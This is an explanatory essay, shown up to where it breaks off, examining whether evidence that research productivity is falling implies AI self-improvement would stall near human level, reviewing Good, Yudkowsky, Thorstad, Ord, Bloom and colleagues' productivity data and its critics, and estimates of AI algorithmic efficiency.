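# Does falling research productivity mean that AI self-improvement would stall near human level?

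## The argument from falling research productivity to a stall

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help even more with the next ones. Some researchers expect this process to sustain itself until AI far exceeds human ability. Others expect it to stall, citing a finding from economics that in many fields, from farming to drug development, each unit of research effort now produces less progress than it did a few decades ago. If AI research follows the same pattern, improvements may become scarcer as AI systems take over the research, and their abilities may level off, perhaps not far above those of the people who built them.

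"Level off" could mean reaching a limit or slowing down. A limit just above human ability would rule out a runaway superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, whereas a slowdown would only postpone one. A delay would still be useful. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a slower rise gives rival projects more time to compete for power and gives humanity more time to learn and react. But only someone who expects a slowdown rather than a limit has a reason to use that time to prepare for superintelligence. The question also matters for near-term forecasts. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, say that AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

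### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument for a runaway process goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

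"Unquestionably" was too strong, because even if a machine can design a better machine, we don't know how much better the new one will be or how long the design will take. Each generation might bring a smaller gain than the one before, in which case the improvements could continue forever without adding up to much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends the idea of an explosion, made this the central issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much further improvement an AI system gets when it uses its improvements to improve itself again.

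Yudkowsky illustrated the issue with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions that one neutron causes. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. But the reactor shows that a process with a feedback loop can either die out or grow, and that a tiny difference in the loop's strength can decide which.

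Whether AI self-improvement has begun is a separate question from how far it will go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from people doing almost all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In that broad sense, the process has begun. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

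### Falling productivity, slowdowns and ceilings

Research effort is the amount of work that goes into research in a field, which economists usually measure as the number of researchers or as spending divided by a researcher's wage. Research productivity is the progress made per unit of effort. In the main economic studies, it is the yearly growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers.

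Research productivity is progress divided by research effort, so a fall in productivity slows progress only if effort grows too slowly to make up for it. Suppose that 100 agronomists raise the yield of wheat by 2% a year, and that a generation later the same 2% takes 200 of them. Research productivity has halved, but wheat yields still rise as fast as before. Similarly, computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of the research fell eighteen-fold, according to an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that Thorstad cites.

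People often use the same words for progress that slows down and progress that approaches a ceiling. If a system's ability, on some scale, doubles in one year, then takes two years to double again, then four, then eight, its progress is slowing down. This is the same as gaining a fixed amount every year, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but the system eventually passes any given level. By contrast, a system that starts at 100 points and gains 50 in the first year, 25 in the second, 12.5 in the third and so on has a ceiling of 200, which it never passes however long research continues.

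In the first example, the tenth doubling would take 512 years, so the prospect of an eleventh would not matter to anyone planning for this century. A slowdown is a practical plateau when the next doubling would take longer than the period anyone cares about. For most purposes this is equivalent to a ceiling, but whether a slowdown qualifies depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

Much of the dispute concerns software progress, meaning AI improvement from better algorithms, data and methods with a fixed stock of computer chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas adding hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

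### The five premises

The case for a stall near human level needs five premises:

1. Research productivity has fallen in most of the fields where economists have measured it.
2. Research on AI follows the same pattern.
3. Research labour supplied by AI would not grow fast enough to offset the fall.
4. If nothing offsets the fall, progress stops, or nearly stops.
5. It does so near human level, that is, near the ability of expert human AI researchers across the whole of their work.

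A simple analogy underlies the first two. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught come from the shallows and take the bait easily. Those left are shrewder and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems, not from whoever works on them, so handing the research to machines would not bring the easy discoveries back. This is a good reason to expect AI research to get harder as it progresses, but it doesn't show how much harder, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on that.

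The comparison with other fields starts to weaken at premise 3, because a better AI system, unlike a better strain of wheat, can help with the research that improves it. Progress in AI therefore adds to the workforce that produces further progress, and the outcome depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Ord explains that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the work done, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate.

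A feedback loop can be too weak to sustain itself. Steve Newman illustrates this in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era. A firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost and cannot use the savings to fund another round of research, let alone a bigger one. But Newman chose the numbers, and if the process had saved 60%, the firm would have recovered the cost within a year and could have funded the next round. The example shows how the loop can fail, but it doesn't establish which figures fit AI.

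Premise 4 combines the claim that progress would stop, which requires a ceiling, with the claim that it would "nearly" stop, which requires only a practical plateau. Whether the second claim holds depends on how steep the slowdown is.

Premise 5 is the only premise that refers to human ability. The other four could all be true of a process that stalled at a thousand times the human level. The one obvious link is timing. AI systems can take over the research only when they are about as good at it as the human researchers, so a stall right after the handover would leave them near human level. But the argument then needs a reason to expect a stall that soon, and the fact that research gets harder is not one. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about forecasting in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. A trend may have to flatten eventually, but not necessarily when forecasters begin to feel that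 it has gone far enough. Energy forecasters expected every year that solar deployment was about to level out, and it kept growing.

### Who claims what

Thorstad did not argue for all five premises, though people sometimes cite him as if he had. He denies what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond people. The versions he has in mind are extreme. In one, from the philosopher David Chalmers, a machine is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The growth must be extreme too. Thorstad uses the example of intelligence that doubles every two years, and so rises about a thousandfold in twenty, to illustrate that steady exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an explosion.

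Thorstad does expect growth to be less impressive than that, and scarcer ideas are only one of his reasons. He says these reasons put the burden of proof on those who believe in the singularity, though they do not make it physically impossible. He also allows that falling research productivity may pose no severe threat to research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but he sees a problem with the many orders of magnitude after that. So he claims that the slowdown would be severe enough to prevent a singularity, but not that progress would stop at human level.

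Newman comes closer to one. He thinks the loop "could easily peter out", and he expects AI to end up "only modestly superhuman" if the growing difficulty outweighs the loop's gains. He finds it conceivable that some principle of complexity makes it increasingly hard to raise intelligence much beyond the human level, because there would be more facts to keep in mind and subtler connections between them. But he also finds it conceivable that AI capabilities would accelerate rapidly within months or years, and at the time of writing he said nobody could yet tell which would happen. He thinks even a halt at a somewhat superhuman level would have profound consequences.

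*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay on the website From the New World, is far more confident. It claims that every research field in human history has reached diminishing returns, and from this it concludes that the probability of recursive self-improvement is far less than 0.01%. The essay uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean near-infinite improvement within weeks or faster, so the figure, even if correct, would leave almost every other outcome open, including AI that passes human ability over a decade and keeps improving.

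The figure is also hard to defend. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, after n cases without an exception, the chance that the next case will be an exception is about 1 in n + 2. Getting below 0.01% would take some ten thousand independent fields, and economists have measured research productivity in far fewer. The essay's own example of long-run growth also fits poorly with a stall. The United States economy still grows at roughly 2% a year, more slowly than it used to, so returns have diminished but growth has not stopped. To its credit, the essay ends by deferring to future evidence.

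Yudkowsky, an opponent of the argument, came closest to stating all of it when he mapped the possible positions in 2013. He used the name "intelligence fizzle" for the case where k is well below 1. Each equal step in performance then requires exponentially more computing power, and an AI system that reinvests its gains soon levels off at a fixed ceiling. In his sketch of such a world, engineers build a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries have already been made, and millions of these machines accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Life carries on mostly as before for centuries. Even in this scenario, the limit near human level is partly economic, because engineers could build smarter machines but people remain cheaper. Between the fizzle and the explosion, Yudkowsky placed a "combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the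 world economy and no single system gets far ahead of the others.

Critics of this argument make two main replies. First, they reject premise 4 because progress can slow as research gets harder, but it need not stop, so AI would still pass any given level, only later than enthusiasts expect. Second, they reject premise 3 because the workforce of AI researchers could grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty, so that progress accelerates despite diminishing returns.

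Ord gives the first reply some support, with a caveat. Diminishing returns alone cannot halt progress in the standard economic models, but he attributes this to the simple equation those models use, and other equations produce a ceiling quite easily. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, make the second reply. They say that the evidence so far points towards acceleration once AI does all the research, but admit that this evidence rests on limited data and stylised assumptions.

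Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks that AI can improve forever. Chan and colleagues expect any acceleration to end when progress meets computational and physical limits, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Ord notes that people generally expect recursive self-improvement to reach some ceiling, and he lists several at very different levels. One is the best that a neural network can do with a given amount of computing power, and far above it are the limits of intelligence itself. He also lists the possibility that self-improvement stalls before any of these because of limitations in the AI system that began it. Premise 5 depends on this possibility, but Ord does not say at what level such a stall would occur.

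## What the studies of research productivity measured

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gathered most of the evidence for premise 1, the widespread fall in research productivity, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They studied the American economy as a whole, computer chips, four crops, medicine and more than a thousand companies, and found a fall almost everywhere. Their best-known result, which also appears in the journal version (2020), is that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

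Their target was an assumption in the theory of economic growth. Many models, following the economist Paul Romer, assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage forever. A country that permanently doubled its number of researchers would then permanently double its growth rate. To test this, Bloom and colleagues split the growth rate into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

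If the assumption is right, research productivity should stay the same from decade to decade. It is calculated from the other two quantities rather than observed directly, so any error in them affects it.

The "effective" number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired rather than a headcount. In an example from Clancy's review of the evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its research effort is 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money goes on equipment and the laboratories employ only 500 people. Without the division by wages, effort would appear to rise just because the economy had become richer.

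### How far productivity fell

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or grown about 35% a year, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues treated that growth rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 and added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers. Research effort rose 18-fold. Since the growth rate had not changed, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. If productivity had held steady, the extra researchers would have made the growth rate 18 times higher.

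The measured fall in research productivity depends on whose spending counts. A narrow measure, which weights each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a fall by a factor of 8, and a broad one gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, but that figure mostly reflects the company's growth, because Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

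Bloom and colleagues measured progress in the whole American economy by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Nearly all of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. At this pace research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

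The table shows the main results from Bloom and colleagues. Each crop has two figures because they measured the research devoted to it in two ways.

| What improved, and when | Yearly change in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7 or 11 |
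| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 9 or 16 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 11 or 21 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Years of life saved per cancer trial, 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 |
| Years of life saved per heart disease trial, 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 |
| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | −11.1% | 6 |

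Falling research productivity is very common but not universal. Cotton research became more productive on one of the two measures. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. The decline in cancer research also looks much smaller, at 0.6% a year, if research effort includes all publications rather than only clinical trials. Among the companies, between 12% and 22% had rising research productivity, depending on how many decades the data covered.

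The yearly rates can also mislead because they don't account for how fast each technology was improving. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips were also improving far faster. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. The result, β (beta), measures how fast further improvement gets harder as the level already reached rises. For chips, 7% divided by 35% gives 0.2, the lowest value in the study. For the economy, about 5% divided by about 1.5% gives a β above 3.

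These numbers imply that each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by about 13%, while a doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would lower it by about 90%. Chip research lost productivity quickly because chips improved so much, not because each step was unusually hard. The yearly decline alone is therefore weak evidence of how severe diminishing returns would be in another field.

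### Percentage gains and absolute gains

These findings depend on what counts as a steady flow of ideas. Bloom and colleagues define it as whatever produces a constant percentage growth rate, so a typical idea, by definition, improves a technology by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. They call this a convenient definition and suggest that a more accurate title for their study would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

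Suppose ten researchers work on a crop that yields 100 bushels an acre, and every year they add 2 bushels. In the first year the yield grows by 2%, or 0.2 percentage points per researcher. Fifty years later the yield is 200 bushels, so the same 2 bushels a year is only 1% growth, or 0.1 points per researcher. By this definition, research productivity has halved, even though each researcher adds as many bushels as before. Bringing growth back to 2% would mean adding 4 bushels a year, which would take twenty researchers. If the original ten continued at the same pace, the yield would keep rising indefinitely by 2 bushels a year.

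Similarly, Clancy notes that US agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from around 100 to around 150, so their annual growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would count this decline as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but their critics would not.

In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, Equitable Growth asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show that the same data give opposite results under different benchmarks. The number of transistors added per year was about 1.16 million times higher in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors,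 but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of switching between the two scales. Crop yields and life expectancy both rose roughly in a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth for crops and absolute gains, in years of life saved, for medicine. The complaint about consistency is fair, and the switch makes the β values hard to compare with the medical results.

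Research productivity still falls when it is measured by absolute gains. The medical figures already use that measure, and they fall. For crops, if yields rose in a straight line while the research aimed at them multiplied, then each additional bushel took more research. Guzey and colleagues point out that the total factor productivity of the US economy also rose in a straight line after 1950, but research effort kept growing over that period. Bloom and colleagues argued in their reply, which Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, that if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, then exponential growth is certainly getting harder.

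Switching to absolute gains therefore reverses the result mainly for chips, where they are a less natural measure than percentage gains. A technique for packing transistors 10% more tightly isn't a bigger idea just because it adds many more transistors to a modern chip than it would have added to one from 1971.

Percentage growth is the right benchmark for the dispute about AI, because an acceleration means a rising growth rate. But a field fails this benchmark when a fixed number of researchers can no longer sustain a fixed growth rate, even if it still adds as much each year as before, as in the example of the ten researchers and their 2 bushels.

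### Disputes over the measurements

Even on the percentage scale, the 18-fold figure for chips is less solid than it looks. Guzey and colleagues make it disappear in four steps:

1. They start from the narrow measure, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors and reduces the factor from 18 to 8.
2. They suppose that half of the remaining research concerned other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves 4.
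3. They suppose that the most gifted engineers moved into software, so that the average chip researcher has a quarter as many ideas, which leaves 1.
4. They suppose that large, ageing firms make it twice as hard to have an idea and get it into production, so that the underlying ideas have actually become twice as easy to find.

Only the first step uses measured data. The last step, unlike the others, accepts that researchers achieve less and offers a reason for it. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the world had as many chip researchers of constant quality in 1975 as in 2005. Neither side does, so they disagree about how far research productivity fell and why.

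The third step does identify a real weakness. Bloom and colleagues assume that wages reflect talent, so they count a lower-paid researcher as less research effort. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree. If a field replaces people like him with less able people at similar salaries, it produces fewer ideas, but its effective number of researchers stays the same.

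Bloom and colleagues also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas, other things being equal. In the usual notation, they set λ (lambda) to 1. The duplication of work that Ord describes would put λ below 1, and part of the measured fall would then come from crowding rather than harder problems. With λ at 0.75, a value Bloom and colleagues try as a check, the 18-fold rise in chip research counts as only about a ninefold one. A blog post, *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas*, accepts the data but argues more generally that many combinations of λ, β and the economic payoff from each idea would fit them equally well. The β values above therefore depend on the other assumptions, and they would be smaller if crowding is serious.

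Critics of the output measures focus on total factor productivity, which reflects anything that changes how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital. Much of that is unrelated to invention. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970, even though income per person had doubled and technology had not regressed. Clancy adds that economists have traced part of the American slowdown since 2000 to causes such as more spending on services and workers moving less often.

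These are good reasons not to trust the 41-fold figure, but weaker reasons to think that research productivity held steady, given how much research effort grew. For productivity to have held steady, true innovation in the 2000s would have to be about 41 times the measured rate, if the figure for the 1930s is about right. As an example of an undercount that large, Guzey and colleagues suggest that a web search engine might be worth $500 a month to a user but earn its owner only $5. But innovation would have to be undercounted this much across the whole economy, and most of what people buy isn't free.

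The company data have a similar problem, since sales and share prices depend on much besides new ideas. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that companies capture only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with the rest going to society. This would create a false decline in research productivity only if the captured share shrank over time, because a constant share leaves the trend unchanged. The article gives some evidence that the share has shrunk, as companies increasingly cite their competitors' patents. But among companies with three decades of data, research productivity measured by sales fell about ninefold, so the share would also have to fall about ninefold to explain the whole decline.

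Another objection is that research productivity could fall within each field without falling overall, because inventors may exhaust one technology and move on to another. An article in Works in Progress compares this to music, where progressive rock produces less that is new than it did in the 1970s but other genres have taken its place. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they studied the whole economy as well as single fields. However, their economy-wide result relies on total factor productivity, their weakest measure. The medical data help a little to answer the objection, because doctors moved through several generations of treatment in that time and the years of life saved per clinical trial still fell.

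### Are markets failing inventors?

The most recent challenge comes from a 2025 working paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who measured inventions more directly by linking American companies to their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports their finding that the average company's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977. The data are too noisy to establish that the ratio rose, but they show nothing like the steep fall that Bloom and colleagues' work would suggest.

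More patents could mean more trivial ones. To check this, Fort and colleagues counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. The patents for the telephone and the typewriter score highly. Companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar of research as they did in 1977.

Asterisk attributes the slowdown in growth to markets. The stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which suggests that companies earn less from inventions of the same quality. In other work that Asterisk cites, the average company's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive companies gained market share from more productive ones. Better technology then adds less to economic growth, because the companies that have it don't grow. Nobody yet knows why this is happening, according to Asterisk, which suggests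 the market power of established companies, regulation and weaker finance as possible causes.

Measuring inventions directly is better than inferring them from sales, but other direct measures give different results. Clancy reviews studies in which the typical scientific paper has become less disruptive, meaning it changes the direction of later work less, and in which patents increasingly cite older science. The share of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine awarded for work less than twenty years old has dropped from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about half. Patent counts also don't measure how much each patent improves a product.

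The market explanation best fits the companies and the economy as a whole. It could also apply to crops, if farmers were slow to adopt better seeds. It doesn't fit chips at all, because Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which doesn't depend on the manufacturer's market share.

If Fort and colleagues are right about those cases, the comparison with AI becomes weaker. A company that finds a better way to train its AI systems can use it in its own research without winning customers first. Evidence that markets reward inventors badly would then be little help in predicting whether such a company runs out of improvements.

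### What economists agree on

Clancy finds that, despite the debate, economists largely agree that the data show, with few exceptions, that it has taken more and more research to keep a technology growing at a constant percentage. Other studies have found the same pattern among companies in China and Germany, and across a range of countries and industries between 1996 and 2015. Several of the few exceptions Clancy found had ended at least a decade before he wrote. He leaves open whether ideas themselves are harder to find, because nobody has worked out how to count them. He also leaves open whether the cause is nature or the way institutions organise research.

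Premise 1 therefore holds up well, provided that "research productivity" has its technical meaning. But Clancy warns against concluding that technology has stagnated, because societies have at least partly made up for lower productivity by putting in more effort. *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, the original team's popular summary of its study in MIT Sloan Management Review, likewise warns only that growth in advanced economies will continue to slow unless research inputs keep rising.

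In chips, those inputs did keep rising. The industry expanded its research effort by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014, which kept density doubling about every two years even as research productivity fell 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this expansion may itself explain why productivity fell so steeply, since a field that hires more researchers gets through its easier ideas sooner. Anyone who argues from falling research productivity to a stall in AI has to explain why AI research could not offset the fall by expanding its effort, as chip research did for 43 years.

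## Whether research on AI follows the same pattern

Bloom and colleagues did not study AI, so premise 2, that AI research follows the same pattern as other fields, needs separate evidence. Thorstad argues for it mostly by generalising. He thinks nearly every search for ideas eventually behaves like his fishing pond, and he gives two examples besides computer chips. In the 1950s, the pharmaceutical industry got American approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, it got approval for fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%, so each percentage point of growth took nearly twice as much research spending.

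Thorstad says that good ideas had become harder to find, and that the researchers had not become lazy, poorly educated or overpaid. Pay affects his figures, though, because he adjusts spending for inflation but not for scientists' wages. His drug figures imply that productivity halved about every nine years. Bloom and colleagues, who divide spending by wages and start in 1970, found that it halved every 20 years.

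Thorstad then asks whether improving AI could be an exception, and answers by citing Moore's law and the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. This evidence is only indirect, because although AI needs chips, designing them is a different activity from finding a better way to train a neural network. Chips also had the mildest diminishing returns in Bloom and colleagues' study, after adjusting for how fast chips improved.

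The chip data are stronger evidence against a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This growth depends on the assumption that improvements get easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom defended that assumption by supposing that a roughly constant research effort had sustained something like Moore's law. Thorstad replies that the effort rose 18-fold, and that without the assumption Bostrom's model would not even produce exponential growth.

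Thorstad attributes the difficulty of research to the problems themselves, not to whoever works on them. He allows that AI researchers may have better memories, learn faster and be more intelligent than human researchers, but he counts these advantages as extra research input, not as higher productivity.

By this accounting, a system that does the work of a thousand people counts as a thousand researchers, each of whom finds less than a researcher used to. That makes premise 2 easy to defend, but everything special about AI then falls under premise 3, which says that AI labour would not grow fast enough to offset the fall in productivity. Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but growth in the workforce compounds too.

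Thorstad's critics have not generally denied that AI research gets harder, and he notes that several models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author instead distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finding it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

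### Three causes of falling productivity

Research productivity can fall for at least three reasons. Researchers use up the easy discoveries, they duplicate one another's work when many of them search at once, and each generation has to learn more before it can contribute. Bloom and colleagues measured the combined effect, but the three causes would not equally affect AI systems doing research.

AI systems doing research would also run out of easy discoveries. Once someone has found an easy way to halve the cost of training a model, nobody can discover it again. But which discoveries are easy depends partly on who is searching. Testing ten thousand small variations to find an idea is hard for a person but may be routine for a machine. AI could therefore make discoveries that people had passed over, but it would use those up too.

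Duplication depends on how many researchers work at the same time, not on how much they have already discovered. It could be better or worse among AI systems than among human researchers. In the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson's co-author compares making n copies of a talented engineer called Ava with hiring n more engineers. The copies would start with the same training and ideas, but they could retrain and come up with new ones. New hires would bring variety, but they would be less and less able as the company worked through the available talent. The co-author concludes that doubling the number of copies would roughly double the research effort.

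A commenter agrees for the first few copies but expects diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The commenter also doubts that five instances of ChatGPT would make the ideas for a research project five times as good. The co-author replies that copies would work on different tasks rather than repeat the same one. That helps with research that can be divided into separate tasks, such as running experiments, but less with deciding which experiments are worth running. Neither side has data on large teams of AI researchers. A company could reduce the problem of shared blind spots by using several different models.

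The need to learn more before contributing, which economists call the burden of knowledge, comes largely from the human lifespan. If reaching the edge of a field takes a person five years longer than it used to, that person has five fewer years for research, and the next student has to start from the beginning. An AI system needs to learn the material only once, and its developer can then copy it as often as the available computers allow. Thorstad concedes "a sliver of truth" here, since machines are good at maintaining large stocks of knowledge. Copying would remove the part of the burden that every human researcher bears separately, but not all of it, because a growing literature makes training more expensive and some know-how never gets written down.

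Some of the fall in research productivity that economists have measured in other fields would therefore not carry over to automated AI research. Nobody knows how much, because the studies don't measure how much each cause contributed, so it's risky to apply a rate of decline from crops or medicine to AI.

### Authors and references in AI papers

A growing burden of knowledge should make research teams larger, because each researcher can master only a smaller part of a field, and reference lists longer, because new work builds on more earlier work. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for both trends in AI papers from 1983 to 2023. The data cover 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations each. The post restricts the journals to old ones so that changes in the mix of publications,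 which have different referencing standards, don't drive the result.

Both numbers rose, as they have in mathematics and economics, and rose faster among the preprints. The post presents this as good evidence that the burden of knowledge in AI is increasing. But more established academics may collaborate and cite more, and the post, unlike the studies of mathematics and economics, doesn't restrict its data to first-time authors. The post includes a guess, made with about 80% confidence, that the result would hold with that restriction.

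A commenter offered a different explanation. Universities now expect graduate students to publish more papers, and students can do this by adding their names to other people's. The commenter also believed that the number of AI papers was growing faster than the number of researchers, which would suggest that ideas were getting easier to find. That inference is doubtful, because pressure to publish would also produce more papers with less in each. Still, the author accepted that the original wording had been too strong and called the data "a weak update" on a belief already supported by patents, where academic customs matter less.

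Even if the author's first reading was right, these data would only weakly support the argument that AI self-improvement will stall. They concern the burden of knowledge, which is the cause of falling research productivity that copyable systems are most likely to escape. The post notes that an AI able to read every relevant publication would not face this constraint, so forecasts based on human researchers might underestimate what automation would add. The data are also counts of authors and references, which don't measure how much progress each researcher makes.

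### How fast AI software has improved

The usual measure of progress in AI software is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. If one model needs a third of the computation that an equally good model needed a year earlier, efficiency has tripled. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model as good at predicting text as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

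Estimates for more capable models vary enormously. Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has collected the main ones, including two he produced with colleagues in 2024 and 2025. The others come from Scher (2025) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). Most of the estimates mainly cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

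| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho, 2026, best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some researchers pick a level of ability and track the least computation that any AI model needed to reach it. This can produce very inaccurate estimates when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that improvement repeated every month, the computation needed would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but their results depend on the statistical model's assumptions. Ho assumed that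 every company had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than Ho estimated.

Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and they may tune their models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks efficiency has grown several-fold a year, since different methods agree on at least that much. In one check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of computation. The improvement on a broad test of knowledge implied that efficiency had grown two- to fivefold a year.

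Thorstad would object that efficiency is the wrong thing to measure. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Tripling efficiency has about the same effect as tripling computing power, so it too may add only a fixed number of points on some test. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Efficiency at least has a clear unit, and its growth can be compared with that of chips, which economists also measured in percentages.

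### Why steady progress can mean falling productivity

On their own, these estimates seem to count against premise 2, because a field whose software improves threefold or more every year doesn't look like it is running out of ideas. But the effort behind those improvements has also grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. The world's stock of AI chips, which companies also need for experiments, has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

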